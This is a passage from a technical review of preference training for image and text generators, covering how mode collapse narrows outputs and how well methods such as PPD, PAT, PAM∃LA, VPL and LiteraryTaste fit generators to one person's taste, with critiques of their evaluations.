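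Random variation may change a picture more than a story. Moving a boat changes the composition, which viewers notice at once, while replacing a coffee mug with a book hardly changes what a story is about. A collapsed image generator might still give Ruth a single boat and a lot of empty space, though under a blazing sky, while a collapsed language model would give her the reconciliation every time and vary only details such as the weather.

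A fairer measure would be the number of outputs a person has to look through to find one they like. In the example with an exponent of 3, the share of dry stories falls from 20% to 5%. The chance that a set of four contains at least one falls from 59% to 19%, and the average number of stories Ruth has to read to find one rises from 5 to 20. At 300 words each, 20 stories take about 23 minutes to read, while 20 pictures fit on a screen or two. The same loss of variety therefore takes up more of a reader's time than a viewer's. The studies so far don't measure variety this way, and they don't show that preference training narrows text more than images.

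### Why collapse blocks personalization

Collapse first causes problems when developers collect preference pairs, because the outputs that people compare usually come from a model. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who has suffered a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, people's choices between them can't reveal that preference. Similarly, if both stories Ruth compares end in a reconciliation, her choice can't show that she dislikes reconciliations.

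To test how much this matters, the researchers took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and had GPT-4o label which answer better expressed a given value. Then they trained Llama models on the labels. When the answers were independent samples, whether from one model or 21, the tuned models beat the originals at expressing the value only about as often as chance would predict. When one model had written a deliberately varied set of answers, the tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the labels and judged the results, so these figures don't measure what people would prefer. But it did so in every condition, so the variety of the answers probably caused the difference.

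Collapse also causes problems when a developer already has a good model of Ruth's taste. Choosing from a batch of stories fails if none of them suits her. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it can reward only stories the model writes during training. If one story in 10,000 avoids a reconciliation and training samples 16 stories per prompt, such a story appears about once every 625 prompts. Using stories from outside the model, such as ones by human authors, can avoid this problem.

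A model may be able to write a kind of story that it never writes by default. Zhang, Milli and colleagues got the varied sets by asking the model for four responses that represented diverse values. On the prompts from their survey, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with an answer that stressed security from 30% to 53%.

### Remedies and their costs

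The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses along with the probability of each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reason that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a well-worn joke, while a request for a distribution is most typically answered with a varied set. After Tulu was trained with DPO, the diversity of its poems was about 30% with this method and 10.8% with ordinary prompts. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters put the average difference between two poems at 2.39, up from 1.90, and between two stories at 3.06, up from 2.74.

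The basic version of Verbalized Sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where more elaborate versions improved it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than human readers, scored the quality. Asking for probabilities may also be unnecessary. A plain request for a list of jokes scored 2.93 for diversity, close to the 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, though it helped much less with poems and hardly at all with stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse.

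Other prompts change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. Embedding diversity rose sharply, and the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes giving the model more content by putting a real or invented author's biography in the prompt. This cut the average similarity of AI-written first chapters by more than 0.1, though the chapters still didn't match the full range of human ones.

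Developers can also strengthen the KL penalty by raising β. Tripling β in the example lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.67, so the three types of story make up 61%, 26% and 13% of the output. But a larger β also weakens the effect of real differences in quality.

Another option is to reverse the penalty. The usual one, KL(π ‖ π₀), averages over what the tuned model produces, so an output that has vanished adds almost nothing to it. KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages over what the starting model produced and grows without limit as any of those outputs disappears. The best generator under this penalty is:

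π(y | x) = β · π₀(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

Here λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If blazing and grey harbours start out equally common and score 2 and 1, then at β = 0.1 the grey ones still make up about 5% of the output. Under the usual penalty, they would make up one picture in 22,000. But the reversed penalty protects bad outputs just as well. If pictures with a six-fingered fisherman took the place of the grey harbours and also scored 1, they would make up about 5% too. Researchers have adapted DPO to this and other penalties since 2023, and they generally find that more variety comes with less reward.

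Diversity-weighted DPO instead gives a preference pair more weight when the chosen story is unlike the other stories for the same prompt. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as reweighting the objective to favour unique answers. Midjourney researchers led by Chung, who also led the work on LiteraryTaste, published the method in 2025. They reported that stories from a model with 8 billion parameters became about as varied as a collection of human-written stories, with only a small loss of quality. A related method, DivPO, selects training examples that are both good and rare. Both methods need several answers to each prompt. They also need accurate quality labels, since a story can be rare because it is bad.

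For images, Chen and colleagues try to remove the bias from the reward model. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture. Their method learns a similar correction as a shift in the prompt's embedding while the generator stays fixed, then trains the generator on the corrected score. They report more variety and higher human ratings than earlier methods. However, the correction is specific to one reward model's biases, so another model would need its own.

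A developer can also train for the best of several outputs instead of the average one. Suppose 73% of people always choose the blazing harbour and 27% always choose the grey one. If each person sees a single picture, the best policy is to make only blazing harbours. If each person sees four pictures and needs to like only one, the best policy is to make 42% of pictures grey, so that about 95% of people find one they like. This training requires a reward that reflects different people's choices, because a score for the average person would still favour blazing harbours. The average picture then pleases 54% of people instead of 73%, so the method suits only products that show several outputs. Showing several outputs is less practical with stories, which take much longer to compare.

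## How well can an image generator be fitted to one person's taste?

To fit images to one person's taste, a system has to learn what that person likes and then get the generator to produce it. Researchers can test whether the system has learned the person's taste by having it predict choices they have already made. Testing whether the generated images suit them is harder, because the person has to look at new images and choose between them. Most studies instead use a language model to predict which image the person would prefer.

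### Describing the user to the generator

Ruth could add "muted colours, lots of empty space" to every prompt, but she would have to know that she likes these things. ViPer, a 2024 method, helps people describe their taste. According to *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, new users comment once on a set of sample pictures, and a language model turns their comments into a list of visual attributes that guides the generator from then on. A comment can explain a reaction, unlike a choice between two pictures, but the user still has to find the words.

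PPD, which Dang, Singh and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, doesn't need comments from the user. The researchers show four of a user's past choices to a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images. They use the model's internal numbers as a summary of the user and feed it into extra layers of an image generator, Stable Cascade. They trained only these layers, using the Diffusion-DPO loss with the summary as an additional input. Once the layers are trained, a new user needs to supply only four choices.

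The summaries contain a lot of information about who the user is. A classifier choosing among 300 users had the right one in its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. But the four examples include the user's own prompts, so the classifier may recognize someone who always asks for anime characters without having learned which of two anime pictures they would choose.

After seeing four of each user's choices, GPT-4o chose PPD's pictures over those of the original Stable Cascade in 83% of comparisons for users from the training data and 78% for new ones. (The paper's abstract gives an average of 76%.) GPT-4o was a fairly good stand-in for the users, since it matched 83% of their real choices. However, the researchers left out pairs on which its answer depended on the order of the pictures, and these were probably the closest comparisons.

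The bigger problem is that the original Stable Cascade had no such preference training, and ordinary preference fine-tuning would also have improved its pictures for most people. These win rates therefore combine a general improvement with a personal one. In a smaller experiment that separates the two better, Dang and colleagues treated three automatic scorers, including an aesthetic predictor, as users. On that predictor's scale, ordinary Diffusion-DPO raised the average score from 5.33 to 5.46, PPD raised it to 5.92, and a generator trained for that scorer alone reached 6.42. One generator can therefore serve several tastes, but it fits each less closely than a separate generator would.

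*PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to simulate 50,153 users, each with about 50 likes and dislikes, and to judge nearly a million pictures as those users. A vision-language model was trained to predict these judgements. Its internal representations then guide the image generator, along with an embedding of one picture that the user liked.

Most of the style match seems to come from that single picture. When the researchers replaced it with another user's picture, a measure of how well the output matched the user's preferred style fell from 59.2 to 53.3. Replacing either of the two summaries of the user's history lowered it by less than one point. If Ruth's example is a grey harbour with a single boat, she will probably get more pictures in that style, but one picture isn't enough to determine whether she liked the grey, the boat or the empty space.

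Fifteen people with design experience judged which of two pictures better suited someone else's history, not which they liked themselves. They chose PrefGen's pictures over those of each rival method in more than 63% of comparisons. ViPer did badly in the automatic tests, but most of those tests used simulated users, and ViPer was designed for people who comment in their own words.

### Mixing user types and sharing adapters

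If most people's tastes are mixtures of a few common ones, a system only has to find the right mixture. Ryu, Hsu and colleagues, in *PIPE*, use this idea:

r_u = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + … + λ_K r_K

Here r₁ to r_K are the rewards of K typical users, and λ₁ to λ_K are the weights that best explain user u's choices. The weights then guide the generator much as PPD's summaries do. PIPE's pictures won 66.2% of comparisons with SDXL's and 63.2% with PPD's. Finding a few weights takes less data than learning a person's taste from scratch, but a mixture can't represent a preference that none of the typical users has.

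Users have also made many specialized generators. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie et al., 2025) collected 242,889 LoRAs (small sets of additional weights) from the website Civitai, along with records of what 57,245 users did with them. The simplest way to use these for personalization is to recommend someone else's LoRA. Choosing from more than 53,000 LoRAs, the best recommender included the next one a person used in its top ten suggestions 18.4% of the time. The recommender predicts real behaviour, but people may pick a LoRA because it is popular or draws a particular subject, and not because they like its style.

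ImageGem also includes a method for making a new LoRA for each user. It treats the weights of a LoRA as a point in space, finds a boundary between the LoRAs a user would like and those they wouldn't, and moves a LoRA towards the liked side:

θ_new = θ + αv

Here θ is the LoRA's weights, v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and α is the distance to move. The likes and dislikes come from a vision-language model, not the user. The model describes the user's most typical pictures, and LoRAs whose sample images fit the description count as liked. This may confuse what people often make with what they like. The researchers tried the method on only a few users, and judged the results with CLIP and a vision-language model.

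### PAT's personal weights

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, present PAT, a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged. They took about 512 attributes, such as art styles, palettes and moods, from ViPer's developers and had a vision-language model mark which ones appear in each of 50,000 pictures. A small network compressed the marks into 50 numbers per picture. A second network learned to score any picture on these 50 dimensions and to give higher scores to the pictures people chose.

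Each user's reward is a weighted sum of the 50 scores:

r_u(c, x) = λ_u · s(c, x), with λ_u = G + b_u

Here c is the prompt, x is the picture, s is the list of scores and λ_u is the user's list of weights. The dot means that each score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. G holds the weights that suit the whole group, and b_u is the user's departure from them. To find the weights, PAT maximizes the following quantity, added up over all the users:

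Σ log σ( λ_u · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] ) − γ · ‖b_u‖²

The sum runs over the user's preference pairs, and σ means the same as in the DPO loss. The last term penalizes large departures from the group. If Ruth has made only a few choices, this term keeps her weights close to G, and as she makes more, her choices outweigh it.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, vivid colour and empty space, and the blazing harbour scores 1.5 higher than the grey one on colour and 1 lower on space. With group weights of 1 and 0.5, the difference in reward is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which again gives a 73% chance of choosing the blazing harbour. If Ruth's weights differ from the group's by −0.8 and +1.2, they are 0.2 and 1.7. The difference in reward is then 0.3 − 1.7 = −1.4, and her chance of choosing the blazing harbour is 20%.

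Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 users with the most preference pairs in Pick-a-Pic's training data. They held out 50 pairs per user for testing and fitted the weights to the rest. In some versions they also retrained the network that produces the 50 scores on these users' choices. The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent:

| Weights | Scoring network left fixed | Scoring network retrained |
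|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| Personal | 74.7 | 77.1 |

Personal weights therefore add 7.6 points to the best shared version. The gain was at least 5.5 points in every group of users, including the group with only 11 to 20 training pairs. At 11 seconds a pair, Ruth could make 20 choices in under four minutes.

### Why 77% may be too high

Pick-a-Pic's app replaces only the rejected image, so consecutive pairs often share an image. Bai and colleagues don't describe any step to keep such pairs together when splitting the data into training and test sets. If a user made 150 choices in an unbroken run and 50 were randomly set aside for testing, there would be a nearly 90% chance that the training data included the pair just before or just after a typical test pair.

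A model can exploit this overlap without learning the user's taste. If Ruth preferred a picture of a grey harbour to one rival in the training data, she probably also preferred it to another rival, and that pair may be in the test data. Fifty personal weights are enough to pick up some features of individual pictures that won. Shared weights are much less able to do this because they have to suit all 631 users. The overlap may therefore inflate the gain from personalization as well as the overall accuracy. Even pairs with no picture in common may come from the same prompt, so the test may partly measure what Ruth likes in harbours rather than her taste in general. Keeping all pairs from the same prompt in either the training data or the test data would remove both problems.

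PAT's shared weights are also a fairly weak baseline. They scored 69.5%, while HPSv3 reached 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic's own test. The two tests use different pairs and may treat ties differently, but personal weights might have added less to a stronger general scorer.

### Searching for the right noise

To make a picture for the user, PAT changes the random static from which the generator starts. In the version that Bai and colleagues used, the starting static and the prompt completely determine the picture. The gradient of the user's reward can therefore go back through the whole process to the static:

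noise_new = noise + ℓ · ∇ r_u(c, picture made from the noise)

Here ℓ is the size of the step. PAT repeats this step 30 times per picture, and each repetition requires a full run of the generator, so a personalized picture takes far more computation than an ordinary one. PAT can serve every user with one unchanged generator, but it can find only pictures that the generator can make from the prompt, so mode collapse still limits the results.

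PAT's pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with those of the unpersonalized generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Pictures from the researchers' reproduction of PPD won 58.5%, and pictures made by adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7%. PAT's pictures scored about the same as the unpersonalized ones on general reward models, so they probably didn't win by being better for everyone.

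However, the judge was GPT-5.5, which wrote a profile of each user from ten of their choices. It then picked the picture that better matched the profile's subjects and style, following instructions to ignore quality. The winning picture therefore better fits a description of Ruth's past choices, but she might still prefer the other one. Bai and colleagues also didn't compare pictures made with a user's own weights to pictures made with someone else's, which would have measured the effect of personalization more directly.

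### Asking the users themselves

PAM∃LA did make that comparison, by asking the users. Its dataset, on which the LAION predictor did little better than chance, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images. Around 15 people rated each image, and each person rated 365 images on average, so we can see where people disagree about the same image.

The PAM∃LA predictor estimates one person's rating from the image, the prompt, a description of the image, the person's age and other background details, and an embedding learned from their past ratings. A new user has no learned embedding, so the predictor builds one from 15 images they have rated. It averages the embeddings of those images, giving more weight to the higher-rated ones. It then uses the average to find the five most similar users in the training data and blends their learned embeddings.

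In 66.3% of pairs, the predictor picked the image that a new user rated higher, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. This small lead is weak evidence of personalization. The researchers appear to have chosen 15 images and five similar users because these settings did best on the test set. The other settings they list gave between 63.7% and 66.2%, and three did worse than HPSv3.

Removing the user embedding also raised accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, averaged over PAM∃LA and two older datasets of photographs and artworks. The predictor's lead over HPSv3 may therefore come from training on similar images and ratings, or from the background details. For users in the training data, however, the embedding raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.1%. Blending five similar people's tastes seems to be a poor substitute for a few hundred of Ruth's own ratings.

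A stricter test uses only pairs on which users disagreed. If one person prefers the first image and another prefers the second, a universal scorer must be wrong about one of them, so it can't beat 50% when the two sides are evenly balanced. The PAM∃LA predictor was right 61.4% of the time for known users and 55.2% for new ones, so it had learned a little about individual taste, though less for new users. Many of its errors on the full test came from pairs of images that a person had rated almost equally. When the researchers left out these pairs, accuracy rose to almost 80%.

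The researchers had a language model rewrite a prompt in 20 ways and an image generator draw the results. The predictor chose the best picture for a given user, and the language model then wrote variations on the winning prompt, for up to five rounds. Repeating the process gave similar results for the same person. One prompt was for concrete walls with hanging plants. Both runs added a mystical forest for one user and produced a city street seen from a low angle for another. This consistency shows that the search isn't random, but a personalized picture may include a setting that the user never requested.

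Six users from the training data then chose between pictures for 18 prompts, without knowing how each had been made. The researchers turned 7,650 comparisons into scores on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points corresponds to this chance of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Pictures tuned to the viewer scored 1065, those tuned to another user 1038, untuned ones 1016, and those tuned to HPSv3 only 959. These scores imply that people would prefer a picture tuned to them over one tuned to another user about 54% of the time, and over an untuned one 57% of the time. Tuning to the viewer gained 49 points over no tuning. Of these, 27 were personal, and the other 22 came from changes that the other users' models also favoured.

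Even 54% is uncertain. The researchers report that both kinds of PAM∃LA-tuned pictures beat the untuned ones by more than the margin of error, but they don't report this for the difference between the two. Six people are also too few to represent users in general, and all six had already rated many images. The paper's examples feature users picked for their divergent ratings, and if the researchers chose the six in the same way, the benefit of personalization would probably be smaller for a random group. But rewriting the prompt is a crude way to control a picture, so a better method might get better results from the same predictor.

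The table compares this result with the win rates from the other studies:

| Personalized by | Compared with | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | Untuned generator | GPT-4o | 78% (new users) |
| PAT | Untuned generator | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
| PrefGen | Other methods | Designers, for someone else | Over 63% |
| PAM∃LA | Untuned generator | The users | 57% |
| PAM∃LA | Pictures tuned to another user | The users | 54% |

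The rates are lowest where the users themselves judged. The methods and generators also differ, so this doesn't prove that language models overrate personalization. But a language model that judges from a profile has no other information about the person's taste, while Ruth reacts to everything in the picture, including details that no method has learned she likes or dislikes.

### Can an interview help?

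In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) used a language model to interview people about their taste, because ratings don't show why someone likes a picture. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5, then answered 35 questions about the subjects, stories and everyday scenes that appealed to them. A language model used each person's answers and ratings to come up with features that might matter to that person, and another model scored each photograph on those features. The system combined these scores with the prediction of an ordinary neural network fine-tuned on the person's ratings.

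The network's predictions alone were off by 0.561 points on average. The whole system reduced this error to 0.549, and a version without the interview reduced it to 0.552, so the interview improved the predictions by only about 0.003 points. Without the interview, the system was no longer significantly better than the network, but this doesn't show that the interview made a real difference, because the two versions performed almost equally well. The system helped more with photographs that people gave the top rating, where its average error was 21% lower than the network's. These are the pictures a user would most want a generator to make, but the figure is based on only 59 ratings.

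Abe and colleagues also had each person rate 45 of the photographs again after at least two weeks. The system's predictions were closer to the first ratings than the second ratings were. The researchers suggest that AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the person can later. Noise in the ratings is a simpler explanation. If each rating is a stable taste plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, a perfect model of the taste is off by 0.80σ on average, because only the rating it predicts contains noise. A second rating is off by 1.13σ, because both ratings contain noise. A system with an imperfect model of someone's taste can therefore still predict their first ratings better than their second ratings do.

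Other people made the worst predictions, even after seeing 255 of a person's ratings and a summary of the interview. They tended to err towards their own tastes. Ruth's neighbour would probably overestimate how much she likes a blazing sky if he likes one himself.

### Personalization in real products

Midjourney introduced personalization in 2024. To start, a user picks the picture they prefer from each of about 200 pairs, and can then apply the resulting profile to any prompt. A setting controls how strongly the profile affects the picture. Version 7, released in 2025, turned personalization on by default. Users can also make a moodboard, a collection of pictures that sets the style without any ranking.

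Gwern ranked images 5,445 times and had the impression that he gained little after about the first 400. That is one user's experience, and it doesn't measure how much his pictures improved. Midjourney gives each profile a code that other people can use, so users could repeat PAM∃LA's test by generating images from the same prompts with their own profile and a stranger's, then choosing the images they prefer without knowing which profile was used.

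Alibaba uses personalized image generation to design clothes. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) describes a system in which a merchant types a description, receives a group of pictures and selects the best ones. The item goes on sale with a generated photograph, and the merchant manufactures it only after enough orders come in. The generator uses facts about the merchant, such as product style and price level, and learns from merchants' choices within each group.

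Shoppers' click and purchase rates were each more than 13% higher, in relative terms, for the AI-generated items than for items designed by people. These results don't measure how much personalization contributed, because the comparison was with human designs and not with the same generator without the merchant's details. The system also fits its pictures to the merchants, while the clicks and purchases came from shoppers. Merchants chose which designs to sell, so their judgement may explain some of the improvement.

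## How well can a language model be fitted to one reader's taste?

A developer can learn what Ruth likes to read from her choices between texts, her description of her taste, or her edits to a draft. Most research on personalizing language models concerns chat answers, and much of it relies on invented users instead of real ones. Only a few studies test prose that people read for pleasure.

### A vector for each user

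Variational preference learning (VPL) gives the reward model a list of numbers, z, that describes the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add z to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B | z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, z) − r(B, z))))

A second network, the encoder, estimates z from a few of the user's earlier choices. It produces a probability distribution and not a single answer, because a few choices could fit several different tastes. Training maximizes:

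average of log P(choice | z) − KL( q(z | earlier choices) ‖ p(z) )

Here q is the encoder's distribution, p is a fixed distribution used when nothing is known about the user, and the average is over values of z drawn from q. The KL term keeps q close to p unless the user's choices provide evidence for a different distribution.

Suppose z is a single number, and the sentimental harbour story scores 1 + 2z more than the dry one. For an unknown user with z = 0, the model gives the sentimental story a 73% chance of being preferred. If Ruth's earlier choices move z to −1, the score difference becomes −1 and the chance falls to 27%.

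Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language only with invented users. Using a dataset with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, they created one user who always chose the more helpful answer and another who always chose the more honest one. They kept only pairs on which the two disagreed, so an ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 scored 49.8%, while VPL scored 74.8%. With four such users, the ordinary model scored 53.5% and VPL 61.5%.

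In the first test, the encoder only had to distinguish between two users. Ruth's taste is not one of two known types, and her choices won't always be consistent. VPL kept its lead when the researchers reversed a quarter of the earlier choices, so it can cope with some inconsistency. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) refines the idea by giving the vector more influence the more clearly a user's choices show a preference.

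### A profile in words

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes the user in ordinary language. A language model generates a possible reason for each of the user's choices and predicts which answer the user picked. SynthesizeMe discards the reasons that led to wrong predictions and checks the rest against other choices by the same person. The language model then writes a profile from the reasons that pass, and SynthesizeMe adds the most informative past choices as examples.

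Ryan and colleagues tested it on the recorded choices of 467 real test users. Some choices came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and others came from PRISM. The researchers kept questions that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs of answers on which five language models disagreed.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, SynthesizeMe raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. But giving the judge only the user's past choices worked at least as well (62.0% and 57.8%), and giving it only the profile worked slightly worse than giving it no information about the user. The profiles were also not very specific to each user. When GPT-4o-mini compared them with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot, it found a strong match for 56% of users, but also for 46%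 to 47% of randomly chosen strangers.

An ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices did better than any of these approaches. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM with no information about who was choosing. Adding profiles to its input raised the scores to 72.2% and 64.0%, gains well within the margin of error. VPL, tested on smaller Llama models, scored about 58% on PRISM, while ordinary reward models of the same sizes scored 62% and 64%. The comparison with VPL is uneven because the ordinary models had more training data, but they had the same data as the versions with profiles.

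A written profile also did little to help the judge in *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model that tried to pick the news headline that best matched a user's style. It was right 49.9% of the time. A reward model trained on users' past headlines did help, but the test counted the headline that shared the most words with the user's own as the best match, and did not measure whether it pleased a reader. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests personal preferences in areas such as art and entertainment, even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every area.

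### Practising on invented people

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) trains a language model to adapt to new users from a few of their choices. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) show the model several choices by one user, then use a loss similar to DPO's to train it to favour the answer that user chose for another question. They repeat this across many users, so the model learns how to use a person's choices and doesn't need retraining for each new one. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, then uses it to answer. The number of choices limits how finely the model can tell people apart, since eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user.

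Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices by invented users. For general questions, they used 1,500 personas, and a language model judged which answer each persona would prefer. Their method, FSPO, beat the original model in 82.6% of comparisons, or 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user. Ordinary preference training, which used no information about the user, already beat the original model in 72.4%.

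In a later test of FSPO, 50 real people chose between some pairs of answers and then saw new answers to 11 questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time. This is stronger evidence than predictions of old choices, because the people judged the new answers for themselves. But the study didn't compare FSPO with ordinary preference training, so we can't tell how much of the preference came from fitting answers to each person rather than improving them for everyone.

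*PRISM-X* (2026) can separate the two. It brought back 530 people whose choices were already in PRISM and had each of them compare four models. One had no personalization, one was trained on everyone's pooled choices, one had extra weights trained on that person's choices, and one received personal information through its prompt. Participants said which response they preferred and, separately, which felt most personalized.

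*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found that people judged 54.6% of personalized answers to be no better than generic ones. The answers came from five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used facts that human annotators had already marked as relevant. Language models acting as judges rated the same answers more highly than people did. Several open models rated answers higher for openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while people were indifferent to them.

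However, the 54.6% includes ties, and the three human judges were rating answers meant for other people. Their ratings correlated at only 0.325 with each other. The actual users might have valued details that did not matter to the judges, or found them more intrusive than the judges did.

### Learning from edits

The method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) turns a user's edits to drafts into a written description of the user's preferences, then uses that description to write later drafts. The tests covered summaries and emails, and GPT-4 simulated the user.

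Using invented editors also has problems. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that some of the preferences given to GPT-4, such as "skillful foreshadowing", hardly affected the text, and others, such as "clear", described what a language model does anyway. Its method infers preferences from the user's own writing instead. That suits emails, which should sound like their author, but Ruth may not write the way she likes other people to write.

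*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to train on an edit. The developer can treat the edited text as preferred to the draft, as an example to imitate, or as the source of a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. If Ruth removes an embrace from the end of a story but leaves a dull opening because she is in a hurry, the preference is still correct, but imitating her version teaches the model to write dull openings. Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. Combining all three methods worked better than using any one of them on two tasks adapted from the 2024 work.

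### Sixty readers in LiteraryTaste

LiteraryTaste is much closer to Ruth's case, because it records real readers' choices between literary passages. Chung and colleagues hired 60 freelancers through Upwork. Each answered a survey about their background, reading habits and tastes, then judged 100 pairs of 150-word passages. Three people judged each pair, so the dataset has 2,000 different pairs.

The passages came from out-of-copyright fiction, previews of modern novels, Reddit stories, poems and stories by expert writers. In 600 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 wrote one of the two passages. Most pairs were random, so a reader might have to choose between a Victorian novel and a Reddit story about aliens. Only 400 pairs were on the same topic, and each of those had one human passage and one AI passage.

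For each reader, Chung and colleagues trained models on 90 choices and tested them on the other 10, then repeated this ten times with different test pairs. The most accurate was ModernBERT, a pre-trained network that they fine-tuned on the reader's choices. They also fitted simpler models to embeddings of the passages and tried prompting general language models. The table shows how often each method predicted a reader's choice, in percent:

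| Method | Accuracy | Epoch selected on the test pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT | 75.8 | Yes |
| Neural network on embeddings | 71.2 | Yes |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 62.4 | No |
| SynthesizeMe profile with o4-mini | 61.4 | No |
| Five example choices in a prompt | About 56 | No |
| Decision tree on embeddings | 54.5 | No |

Chung and colleagues also combined the three readers' choices on each pair by majority vote. A ModernBERT trained on these pooled choices was right 67.7% of the time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did equally well with no examples. The personal models' 75.8% is therefore an apparent gain of eight points over the pooled model.

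### The best of ten epochs

Chung and colleagues trained ModernBERT for ten epochs (passes through the training data), tested it after each one and reported the best result. Choosing the best result inflates the score, because after some epochs the model does well on the test pairs by luck. The effect is large when there are only about ten test pairs.

A model that guessed at random would average 50% on ten pairs. If its ten epochs were independent sets of guesses, the best one would average about 74%. Real epochs are far from independent, since each starts from the network that the last one produced, so picking the best epoch must inflate accuracy by less than this. But three independent tries could be enough to produce the headline result, because a model whose true accuracy was 62.4%, the same as logistic regression's, would average 75% on the best of the three.

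The pooled model had a much smaller advantage of the same kind, because its test sets contained about 200 pairs. With that many pairs, the best of ten sets of random guesses would average only about 55% correct.

The other results also suggest that the inflation is substantial. In the table, only the two methods with this selection score above 63%. The neural network beat logistic regression by nearly nine points on individual readers but had no significant advantage on the pooled choices, which had many more training pairs and larger test sets. Selection on tiny test sets would produce this pattern, although pooled choices may also suit simple models better. ModernBERT still reached about 70% with only 15 training choices per reader. This could mean that tastes are easy to learn, but selection could also account for much of that score.

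Averaging over 60 readers and ten test sets gives the 75.8% a margin of error of about one point. But it doesn't remove the bias from selecting the epoch, because that selection pushes all 600 results in the same direction. Chung and colleagues could have avoided this bias by setting aside some of the 90 training choices to pick the epoch.

### What logistic regression shows

Logistic regression has no epochs to choose from, so its 62.4% is more reliable. It is probably lower than the best achievable accuracy, because the method can learn only one direction in the embedding space for each reader. A single direction can't represent, for example, a reader who likes dry dialogue in stories but not in poems.

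The 67.7% for pooled choices is a poor baseline for it, because the pooled model predicted majority votes and not individual choices. Two readers agreed about 57% of the time, which implies that a reader sided with the majority of three, counting their own vote, in about 79% of pairs. If a model matches the majority in 67.7% of pairs, its accuracy on one reader's choices should therefore be about:

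0.677 × 0.79 + 0.323 × 0.21 = 0.60

The true figure may be a point or two higher, since the pairs that all three readers agreed on were probably easier to predict. This error works in the opposite direction from the selection problem. If the 75.8% were reliable, personalization would add about 15 points, not eight. But logistic regression's personal accuracy is only about two points above the estimated 60%.

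The gain from fitting a separate model to each reader was larger in another comparison. Chung and colleagues trained one logistic regression on many readers' choices and survey answers. It predicted 55.1% of those readers' other choices, compared with 62.4% for separate models. But the shared model fitted its training choices much better than new ones, so it was a weak baseline.

A more complicated shared model used the survey answers to adjust the weights of a logistic regression. It correctly predicted 63.4% of choices by readers who weren't in its training data, slightly more than the personal logistic regressions did when trained on 90 of each reader's choices. The shared model's training data did include most of the other readers' choices on the same pairs, which may have helped a little. A simple model trained on 90 of Ruth's choices might therefore predict her other choices no better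 than a shared model trained on thousands of choices from other people.

Survey answers added little to what a model could learn from choices. Given only a reader's survey, o4-mini predicted 61.4% of choices correctly, compared with an estimated 60% with no information about the reader. Adding the survey to a SynthesizeMe profile didn't help. A shared ModernBERT with the survey in its input scored 54.4%, but it barely fitted its training data, so the low score reflects failed training and doesn't show that stated tastes are useless.

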